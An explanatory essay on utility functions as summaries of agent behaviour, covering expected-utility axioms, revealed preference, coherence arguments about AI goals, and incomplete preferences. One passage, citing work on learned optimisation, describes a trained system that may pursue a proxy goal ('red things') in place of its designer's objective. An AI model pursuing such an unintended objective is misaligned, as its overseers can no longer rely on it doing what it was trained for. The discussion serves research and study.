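# Utility functions as summaries of agent behaviour when preferences are learned, incomplete or random

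## What does a utility function say about an agent?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. The agent can be anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, philosophers use them to work out what consistent choice involves, and computer scientists use them to describe the goals of artificial systems. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who showed in 1738 that a sensible person may prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing. Both are worth $100 on average, but the second hundred dollars may bring less benefit than the first. Frank Ramsey sketched the modern version in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944. They started from the agent's preferences and asked when numbers exist that describe them.

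### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function is built from a preference relation, which specifies, for any two options, whether the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second. An agent strictly prefers B to A if it ranks B at least as high as A but not A at least as high as B. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 500. This is an ordinal utility function. Only the order of its numbers is meaningful, so averages of them are meaningless. Suppose one gamble gives an equal chance of prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another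 gives an equal chance of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 to 3.

Utilities that can be meaningfully averaged require a richer record of choices, one that includes lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose the traveller, who ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller takes the lottery when p is close to 1, takes Bangkok when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between, say p = 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the probability at the point of indifference, 3/4. Utility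 functions built this way are cardinal, meaning that the distances between their numbers carry information as well as the order.

We can use these numbers to work out choices the traveller has not yet faced. Suppose the traveller can either go to Bangkok or take a lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff, a 40% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is exactly as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, so we can replace the lottery's 40% chance of Bangkok with a 30% chance of Cardiff and a 10% chance of Amsterdam. The lottery then gives a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. This is worse than the 75% chance of Cardiff that is as good as Bangkok, so the traveller should decline the lottery and go to Bangkok. Calculating the lottery's expected utility, 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7, is a shorter way of doing the same reasoning.

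### The four axioms and the theorem

A utility function can replace an agent's preferences only if those preferences have the right structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result requires the agent's preferences over lotteries to meet four conditions.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it ranks one at least as high as the other. A person violates completeness if they cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, and do not think the two outcomes equally good either. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, indifference does not violate completeness, since a person who is equally satisfied with an apple and a banana has still made a judgement about the pair. Whether violations are possible depends on what "preference" means. If an agent prefers whatever it picks, its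 preferences are automatically complete, because it has to pick something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the pick, and an agent may lack such a judgement.

An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. A car buyer who compares each pair of cars by whichever feature stands out can violate transitivity by preferring B to A for its speed, C to B for its safety and A to C for its looks.

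Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability at which a lottery on A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however small, to gain $10 violates this requirement. Many people describe themselves this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

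Independence is the condition that people most famously break. Suppose options A and B are each mixed with the same third option C, in the same proportions. Independence requires an agent to rank the mixture containing B at least as high as the one containing A if and only if it ranks B at least as high as A. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate this condition. In the version below, the chooser draws one ticket out of a hundred.

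| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is safe, and L3 to L4, because in that pair they may well get nothing anyway. But L1 and L2 have the same last column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. No utility function fits both choices, because if u is utility, L2 beats L1 only if 0.34 u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and L3 beats L4 only if the former is smaller. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people who choose this way have made a mistake or the axiom is too strong.

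According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The holiday example contains most of the proof. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity guarantees that, for each outcome in between, the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes with some probability. Independence lets us replace each outcome with its equivalent gamble, so we can compare lotteries by their total chances of the best outcome.

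The theorem establishes only that such a function exists. An agent can satisfy the axioms without storing the function's values or calculating with them. The theorem leaves open why it is still worth describing such an agent by a utility function.

### What the numbers leave open

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. The new numbers are four times the old ones plus one. In general, if two utility functions represent the same preferences by expected utility, you can turn one into the other by multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation.

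Changing the scale preserves the ratios of differences between utilities. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But the change can alter the size and sign of any single utility, so a utility of 5, or of minus 200, is uninformative until we know what else is on the scale.

Comparisons between agents fail for the same reason. Suppose two travellers both have the preferences above and have two tickets to share, one to Cardiff and one to Bangkok. If both travellers are on the 0-to-1 scale, total utility is 1.75 whoever goes where. Multiplying the second traveller's utilities by four leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but the total is now 4.75 if the second traveller gets Cardiff and 4 if the second traveller gets Bangkok. One traveller might love Cardiff and the other might merely find it the least bad option, yet their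 choices, even among lotteries, could be identical. Adding or comparing utilities across agents requires a further assumption about how the scales line up, which the theorem does not provide.

### Utility and reward

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, designers usually specify goals with a reward function instead. This gives a number for each step, depending on what the system observes and does, and the system learns to make the sum of these numbers large. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected value of such a sum. Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for this to be true.

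Any utility function over whole histories can be converted into rewards for each step that add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. Each step's reward is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. This reward may depend on everything that has happened since the beginning, whereas practical systems mostly use a reward that depends only on the latest step. The four axioms are not enough to guarantee a reward of that kind. A fifth axiom is needed, which requires that placing the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor between zero and one that depends only on the step.

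A commuter can take the coast road or the hill road, and wants to come home by a different road from the one taken that morning. A utility function over whole days can represent this preference by giving 1 to days with two different roads and 0 to the rest. A reward for the evening step alone has to favour one road, which will be wrong after one of the two possible morning choices. In terms of the fifth axiom, the morning's choice reverses the preference between the evening roads, which a factor between zero and one cannot do. The problem is solved if the evening step also records the morning's road.

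So a reward function is a more restrictive description than a utility function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) warns, based on a closely related result, that an observer who models an agent's preferences with a summed reward may describe them poorly unless the preferences meet the extra condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a designer who uses only such rewards has already ruled out goals that can't be compared with one another, because the axioms include completeness.

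### Four things called "the agent's utility"

Writers also use "utility" for quite different things, so it is easy to prove something about one and then draw a conclusion about another.

People sometimes use "utility function" to mean the objective that a designer wrote down or trained the system on. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this the base objective, and they use a maze to explain why a trained system need not pursue it. Suppose the designer rewards a system for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. The system may learn to head for doors or for red things, and only a maze with blue doors and red distractions would show which. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in many training set-ups reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and is better thought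 of as a tool that shapes the system than as a scale on which the system ranks outcomes. The written objective is also an unreliable guide to what the designer wants, because reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

Another candidate is a quantity that the system computes internally and uses to select its actions. If a system searches through possible actions or plans for one that scores well, the score is literally its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this the mesa-objective and stress that a trained system may not have one. Recent work on language models has found internal quantities that look something like utilities. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered two models pairs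 of tasks, estimated a utility for each task from the models' picks, and looked for a direction in the models' internal activity that would predict those estimates. On held-out tasks, the correlation was about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in the other model. In Gemma, adding this direction to the model's activity on the text of one task and subtracting it on the text of the other could move the chance that the model picked the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

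That is good evidence that the direction plays a part in the model's choices, but not that the model maximises anything. An internal quantity labelled "value" can also turn out to represent something other than desirability. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in the model Qwen3-8B that tracks whether its current approach is likely to succeed. Increasing the model's activity along this direction made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack on mathematics problems. But when they raised this "value" on the words for one option in a list, the model did not pick that option more often, which suggests that the quantity is closer to confidence than to desirability.

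A utility function can also be one that an observer fits to an agent's choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern function is of this kind when the observer infers the preference relation from what the agent picks. Hubinger and colleagues call the function that a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover the behavioural objective. Fitted functions are easy to construct. Even a bottle cap has one, which assigns 1 to whatever the bottle cap does and 0 to everything else. A fitted function also need not match either of the objects above. An observer who watched the maze system only among red doors could fit "reach doors" and "reach red things" equally well, regardless of what the designer had rewarded or what the system was computing.

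Finally, "utility" can mean what is good for the agent, its welfare. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher Broome says he thinks this usage has done real damage, because economists came to treat the fitted function as a measure of welfare without an argument. Suppose a person's good is measured by the number of hours spent thinking about philosophy, and the person prefers one hour for certain to an even chance of two hours or none. A utility function equal to the square root of the hours fits this preference, since the certain hour scores 1 and the gamble about 0.71. But by assumption two hours are twice as good for the person as one, and the fitted utility of two hours is only 1.41. The function curves because the person is cautious about risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow had made a similar objection in 1951. He pointed out that one could replace the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale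 by its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root. John Harsanyi, another economist, held that the scale does measure how important things are to people. Broome thinks Harsanyi reached this view by misreading the word "utility", though he grants that a better argument for it was available.

The same gap exists for AI systems. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let language models move between virtual rooms containing different kinds of messages, and compared where the models went with their stated preferences. The two often agreed, more closely in some models than in others. Tagliabue and Dung treat preference satisfaction as a possible proxy for welfare, if the models have any, and say they are uncertain whether they have measured it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) treats welfare-like states in models mainly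 as a safety issue, separate from the question of moral status.

From here on, "utility function" means the fitted one unless stated otherwise. Fitting it was easy in the holiday example because the traveller had an exact point of indifference, told us what it was, and would have given the same answer the next day. Fitting is harder for real agents. Usually an observer has to learn the function from a limited record of choices, which might show only that Bangkok's utility is between 0.7 and 0.8. The preferences may also be incomplete, so that over a whole range of probabilities the traveller neither prefers the lottery or Bangkok nor thinks them equally good. A set of utility functions then describes the traveller better than any single one. Or the choices may be partly random, so that a traveller offered the same choice ten times takes the lottery four times and Bangkok six times.

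## Why describe an agent by a utility function it may not contain?

An economist who fits a utility function to shoppers has to defend the claim that the function exists, whereas an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot does not. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats this as a difference between two research cultures. Economists put most of their effort into recovering objectives from data, while reinforcement learning researchers usually take the objective as given and look for a good way to pursue it. Some people who recover objectives value a utility function as a short description that predicts new choices, however the agent works inside. Others expect training or competition to turn agents into something close to real utility maximisers, but a utility function's success at predicting choices is not evidence of this.

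### A short description of many choices

Recording how someone ranks 100 outcomes, pair by pair, takes 4,950 comparisons, while a utility function holds the same information in 100 numbers. The saving is much greater for lotteries over those outcomes, because there are infinitely many of them and the same 100 numbers rank them all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise utility functions on most other grounds but agree that compactness is part of what makes them useful. A list of comparisons would also give little guidance in a choice that was not on it.

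A utility function can summarise choices only if they follow a pattern, and economists know exactly which pattern is needed for ordinary shopping. *Rationality in Economics* recounts that economists found consumers' responses to changes in prices and wealth too complex to explain as the maximisation of any objective quantity, so they postulated subjective utility functions that nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead, an approach now called revealed preference theory. If a shopper buys one basket when another cost no more, the purchase reveals that the shopper ranks the first at least as high. If the other basket was cheaper, it reveals a strict preference, because the shopper could have bought the other basket and spent the change on more food.

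Suppose Ann and Ben each spend $3 a week on rice and beans.

| | Rice, per kg | Beans, per kg | Ann buys | Ben buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $3 | $2 | 1 kg of rice | 1 kg of rice |
| Week 2 | $2 | $3 | 1.5 kg of rice | 1 kg of beans |

In week 2 Ann could have repeated her first basket for $2, so she reveals that she prefers the second. In week 1 the second basket would have cost $4.50, so her first purchase doesn't reveal how she ranks the two, and her purchases are consistent. Ben's purchases are inconsistent. In week 1 he bought rice when a kilo of beans would have cost less, and in week 2 he bought beans when a kilo of rice would have cost less, so he reveals a strict preference for each basket over the other.

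With more purchases, a contradiction can run through a longer chain of baskets. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictory chains of any length, in which each basket is revealed to be at least as good as the next and the last is revealed to be strictly better than the first. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that rises with every good fits the purchases exactly.

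The proof, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, shows how to build the function. Give each purchase t a utility level u(t) and a positive weight w(t). For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + w(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices).

For Ann, a level of 0 for her first basket and 1 for her second work, with both weights equal to 1. In week 1 her second basket would have cost $1.50 more than her first, and 1 is less than 0 + 1.50. In week 2 her first basket would have cost $1 less than her second, and 0 is equal to 1 − 1. The utility of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans is the smaller of 3r + 2b − 3 and 2r + 3b − 2. In week 1 a basket costs 3r + 2b, so nothing Ann can afford scores above 0, the score of the kilo of rice she bought. In week 2 nothing she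 can afford scores above 1, the score of the 1.5 kilos she bought. Ben's case has no solution because each week the basket he passed over cost $1 less than the one he bought, so each basket's level would have to be lower than the other's.

The requirement that utility rises with every good is essential. Without it, a constant function fits any purchases, because the shopper is then indifferent between all baskets. Which baskets were on offer also matters. If the shop sells only whole kilos, Ben could afford just one bag each week, and a utility function that counts bags fits both his purchases. He wastes a dollar each week, but that matters to him only if he could have spent it on something else. *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022) reports a result by the economist Hal Varian that if the observer's records leave out purchases of even one good, GARP can never rule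 out utility maximisation from the remaining data.

### How well do real purchases fit?

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. In an experiment, the same customers divided tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, 22 times at different exchange rates. In the experiment, 28.2% of them never violated GARP, compared with 15.5% in the supermarket. Most of the rest came close to satisfying it, and on average, shrinking the budgets by less than 6% removed all the violations in either setting.

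But the customers who were most consistent in the experiment were no more consistent than the others when they shopped in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues also compared each customer's choices with a shuffled version, in which they randomly reassigned the customer's spending shares among the budgets. In the experiment, 77% of customers were significantly more consistent than their shuffled versions, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. Someone whose shares hardly change from month to month gets a high consistency score under any shuffle, so a high score in the supermarket is weak evidence that the customer was weighing prices against tastes.

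Tests like these also get easier to pass as the number of goods grows. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) simulated shoppers who picked baskets at random, at prices that varied as much as those in American grocery records. With 10 purchases and 24 goods, 99.96% of these shoppers satisfied GARP. To violate it, a shopper must buy at least one basket weighted heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap in some other week, and random spending over many goods is almost never that lopsided.

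Extra assumptions make the test harder to pass. If we assume that the 24 goods fall into six groups of four, and that a shopper's ranking within each group does not depend on what they buy from the other groups, at most 7% of the random shoppers pass. So finding a utility function that fits is informative only if the observer has limited in advance what utility can depend on.

### Acting "as if"

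In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage answered the complaint that nobody calculates expected utilities before choosing. They compared the chooser to an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by assuming that the player knows the laws of mechanics, measures the angles by eye and solves the equations instantly. No player does this, but the prediction works because someone who could not get roughly the same results by other means would not be an expert. They argued that we can likewise use predictions to test the hypothesis that people act as if they maximised expected utility, whether or not people think they choose this way.

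This defence works only for the kinds of choice in which the agent behaves as if it were maximising the function. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose choices fitted utility maximisation were often following simple rules that mimic it. Suppose Carol always spends half her food budget on rice and half on beans. At any prices, her purchases exactly maximise the product of the two quantities. She is then offered two sealed boxes, one with 3 kilos of each food and the other with 1 kilo of rice and 8 of beans. The fitted function assigns 9 to the first box and 8 to the second, so it predicts that she will take the first. Carol's rule gives no answer, since there is no budget to divide. She will have to choose in some other way, and an observer could not have learned this from her purchases, however many they saw.

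The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the "as if" idea a more ambitious form. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants best. The intentional stance is the only practical one for a human playing a good chess program, because the player can't hope to trace the program's circuits but can predict its moves quite well by looking for the best ones.

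Friedman and Savage did not need to settle whether people have utilities at all. Dennett thought that if the intentional stance predicts a system reliably and in rich detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. A thermostat has them only in a minimal sense, because a description of its switch predicts everything it does just as well as saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees.

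### Selection against waste

A different defence is that capable agents should become more like utility maximisers over time. The argument is that each violation of the axioms exposes an agent to some loss, and that training, evolution and markets favour agents that avoid such losses. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example. Someone who will pay a little to swap onion pizza for pineapple, pineapple for mushroom and mushroom for onion can end up with the original slice and less money. An agent with a consistent ranking would not make all three trades. Some writers on AI risk have gone further and concluded that advanced AI systems will pursue goals.

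This argument has several weaknesses. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that the theorems usually cited establish any such loss for every agent that fails to maximise expected utility, and agents with incomplete preferences are a particularly disputed case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a proof by the economist Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute in a reasonable time choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent that uses easily computed but slightly inconsistent rules may therefore do better than one that tries to satisfy the axioms. Competition can also protect inconsistent agents. The economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argue that a competitive market drives out traders who make their living by exploiting other people's inconsistencies.

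The step from avoiding waste to having a goal is more doubtful still. Arbital grants that the pizza argument does not establish which topping is best, since at least six rankings would avoid circular preferences. We also cannot tell whether an agent is wasting anything until we know what it values. A robot that drives round the same block all night is wasting its battery if it is trying to deliver parcels, but not if it values driving round the block.

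If a designer scores the robot on parcels delivered, driving in circles lowers the score, and training will tend to remove that behaviour. But then the scoring explains why the robot delivers parcels, and the argument from consistency adds little. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts defends the more modest claim that pressure towards consistency still pushes agents towards goals. This is plausible for a robot that already tries to deliver parcels some of the time, since it has something to gain from dropping its other habits, but less plausible for a robot that has never tried.

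### The triviality objection

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah based a general objection on this gap. An observer can fit a utility function to any agent, just as they can to the bottle cap in the previous section. For a robot that twitches at random, the observer can define the utility of a whole history as the number of moments at which the robot does what it would in fact do, given everything that has happened so far. The robot's actual behaviour then has the highest possible utility. If every possible agent maximises some utility function, we learn nothing about an agent from being told that it does.

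AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, so coherence does not logically require goals. People may well build AI systems with goals because such systems are useful, and Shah did not conclude that AI systems will lack them. But the reason to expect goals is then how people build and train AI, not a theorem about consistent preferences.

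The axioms fail to exclude the twitching robot because its outcomes are whole histories, and no history occurs twice. The philosopher John Broome gives an example of the same problem. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, where the sights bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look circular, but Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes, and that he ranks them differently. If he may always reply this way, nobody can violate transitivity.

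Broome solves this by counting two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice must then defend his reply, for instance by arguing that cowardice makes staying at home worse. Ordinary decision theory also limits which outcomes count as different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a person who takes an umbrella gets the same outcome, "encumbered, dry", whether or not it rains. If the two cases counted as different outcomes just because the weather differed, the person could rank them in any way.

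The online post *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows how much such a limit can rule out. Suppose a traveller can move each day between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and utility depends only on the city where the trip ends. Consider the policy of staying wherever one starts. If this policy is optimal, Cardiff must be at least as good as Bangkok, because a traveller who starts in Cardiff passes up Bangkok. The same reasoning applies in both directions to every pair of cities, so the policy is optimal only if all three have the same utility, in which case every other policy is optimal too. More generally, the theorem shows that a policy fits no utility function over final states except a constant one exactly when its contradictory choices link all the final states together.

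So utility maximisation does exclude some behaviour once utility depends only on distant results. However, the theorem assumes a world without uncertainty, and the post notes that if utility may also depend on earlier steps, every policy is again optimal for some utility function. Shah asks why we should expect an AI system to care only about distant results. Staying put may also be reasonable, for example if a traveller cannot rank the three cities and sees no reason to move.

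Another reply keeps the outcomes unchanged but requires the description of the agent to be simple. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* compares the lengths of two programs that predict the same system. One describes the system's mechanism, and the other describes a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. For the twitching robot, the program with the goal is longer and predicts no better. For a strong chess program, "it tries to win" is far shorter than a description of its circuits. This is close to Dennett's point about the thermostat. It also makes having a goal a matter of degree, which seems right, though the result can depend on the choice of programming language.

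The reply to the triviality objection that works best in practice is to test whether a utility function predicts new choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function gives apples a somewhat higher value than oranges. Another gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. Both fit perfectly, but only the first helps an observer predict what the person would do in a different shop. An observer can fit a function to half of an agent's choices and test it on the other half, as researchers now do with language models. Shah's construction can't predict choices in this way, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent will do. Triviality is therefore a serious objection to inferring goals from consistency, but a much weaker objection to using a utility function to forecast.

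### Does the function describe something real?

Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function that predicts an agent's new choices also describes something in the agent's mind. Behaviourists hold that a preference is a pattern in what the agent chooses or would choose, and that a utility function summarises this pattern. Mentalists hold that preferences are mental states that cause choices, and that choices are only one kind of evidence about them.

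Daniel Hausman defends the mentalist reading with the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo does not prefer death to life with Juliet, although he seems to choose it. We cannot infer his preference from his choice without knowing what he believed. Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that science has no general rule against unobservable things. Physicists accept electrons because theories that include them explain the evidence well, and we can justify accepting preferences in the same way.

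Johanna Thoma takes the other side. Thoma grants that an observer has to know how Romeo saw his options, which means knowing something about his mind. But once the observer has described those options correctly, as death or life without Juliet, the preference between them can still be a pattern of choice. Economists can then avoid committing themselves to any particular psychology, which is what they wanted from revealed preference theory. The post on the toy theorem likewise treats coherence arguments as being about the preferences a system's choices reveal, whatever other preferences the system may have.

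Thoma's version seems enough for forecasting familiar kinds of choice, but the mentalist reading has an advantage when circumstances change. A mentalist can treat the internal direction that Gilg and colleagues found in language models as evidence about the models' preferences, and can ask whether it would still operate in a new setting. Mentalists also have a shorter answer to Shah, which is that the twitching robot has no preferences, whatever function fits its movements, because it has no state that represents one history as better than another. Behaviourists have to appeal to simplicity or prediction instead.

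### Values and reasons

Even a mentalist may think that preferences don't adequately describe what motivates people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference merely orders two options, and that people construct such orderings from reasons and values such as honesty, health and beauty. A utility function has the same limitation, because it represents the result of someone's deliberation but not the reasons behind it.

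The omission matters when we predict choices about new options. Suppose two people both have the previous section's utilities for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. One has family in Cardiff and friends in Bangkok. The other likes street markets and has heard that Cardiff's are the best. If a travel agent adds Marrakesh to the list, the second person is probably interested and the first probably isn't, but we can't predict this difference from their utilities for the other three cities, which are identical.

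A defender can reply that no summary is meant to contain everything, and that utility should be defined over features of the options instead of their names. The function for the first traveller would then take the number of relatives and friends in each city as an input, and the function for the second would take the quality of the markets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this reply but doubt that it is enough. Many values are not features that an observer can identify directly. Whether a research paper is novel, for example, depends on what everyone else in the field has already written. The defender can accept this and allow inputs of any complexity, but some other model then has to supply the judgements, and the utility function performs only the last and easiest step of adding them up.

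Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree most with defenders of utility functions about the second stage. One of their examples is someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Any single utility function that covers both options implies a rate of exchange between freedom and security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to settle on such rates within a particular task or role, so a utility function may describe how someone shops for groceries or plans a delivery route. But if the person choosing between countries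 has never settled on a rate, an observer who fits a single utility function will attribute to them a ranking they never made.

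## How can an agent be described if it ranks only some options?

Someone who has never decided how much material security they would trade for political freedom can still have firm preferences. They may prefer living in a free country on a higher income to living there on a lower one, but have no view on whether either is better than living in a secure country. Economists can describe this person with a set of utility functions instead of a single function, which captures the preference for a higher income without inventing a ranking of the two countries.

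### Where gaps come from

A preferential gap is a pair of options that an agent neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Conflicting values are one cause. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, gives the example of a car buyer who cares about price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. The buyer will prefer a car that is better in all four respects, but if one car is safer and the other is cheaper, the two may form a preferential gap.

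An agent can also contain several decision-makers. The online post *Why Not Subagents* imagines a system in which John and David share one pizza and can each veto a swap. Both prefer sausage to mushroom, so the system swaps mushroom for sausage. They disagree about anchovy and pepperoni, so the system keeps whichever of those it has. A committee that acts only when its members agree also has incomplete preferences.

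Other gaps exist only because the agent has not formed a view yet. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions options whose properties are obscure, and comparisons that take too much time or other resources to work out. Research might close these gaps, whereas someone with conflicting values can know everything about two options and still be unable to rank them.

### The small-improvement test

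An agent that does not rank two options can look indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent also prefers neither. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) gives the example of a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose someone prefers neither, and the accounting firm then raises its offer by $500 a year. If they had considered the two careers exactly equally good, they would now prefer accounting, because the job is better than one they valued just as much as skydiving. Many people would still be undecided, which means they were not indifferent to begin with.

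The argument relies only on transitivity. Boot notes that the philosopher Joseph Raz described the same phenomenon in 1986 and called it the "failure of transitivity", meaning that the absence of a preference is not transitive. The person has no preference between the better-paid accounting job and skydiving, or between skydiving and the ordinary accounting job, but prefers the better-paid accounting job to the ordinary one.

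A single utility function can also explain this pattern if the person can't detect small differences. Suppose they notice only differences in utility above a threshold of 1. If accounting has utility 0, skydiving 0.75 and better-paid accounting 1.5, they notice that the better-paid accounting job is better than the other one, but notice no difference between skydiving and either accounting job.

A version of the test by Hare (2010) can rule out the threshold model, in which an agent notices a difference in utility only if it is greater than 1. In the test, both options are improved, so that the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but it still has no preference between A+ and B or between B+ and A. Under the threshold model, each improvement must be greater than 1, so together they total more than 2. A+'s lead over B and B+'s lead over A add up to the same total, so at least one of them must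 be greater than 1, and the agent would notice it. An agent with no preference in either case therefore does not fit the model.

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement test shows about value. Chang thinks that the careers are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", besides better, worse and equally good. Boot defends Raz's view that they are incomparable. This disagreement makes little difference to a description of the agent, because on either view the agent has no ranking and a small bonus does not create one. *The small improvement argument* (2008) defends a third position, that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than". This matters more for a description, because if it is vague whether an agent prefers A to B, any exact boundary we draw around the gaps in the agent's preferences is partly our own invention.

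### One utility function that respects every preference

Suppose the person choosing a career has two utility functions, one that emphasises adventure and one that emphasises security. They prefer one job to another only if at least one function ranks it higher and neither ranks it lower.

| Job | Adventure | Security |
|---|---|---|
| A (accounting) | 2 | 4 |
| A+ (better-paid accounting) | 3 | 5 |
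| B (skydiving) | 4 | 2 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but one ranks B above both and the other ranks B below both. The person therefore has a gap between A and B and another between A+ and B.

We can always turn such a partial ranking into a complete one. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, sets out the method that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. We take an unranked pair, put one option above the other, add whatever follows by transitivity, and repeat until no unranked pairs remain. For the three jobs, this can give any of three rankings, from best to worst: B, A+, A; A+, B, A; or A+, A, B.

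Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents whose preferences over lotteries may be incomplete. Whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the utility function must give the preferred lottery a higher expected value. However, a lottery may have a higher expected value than another without the agent preferring it. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, calls such functions Aumann utilities. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

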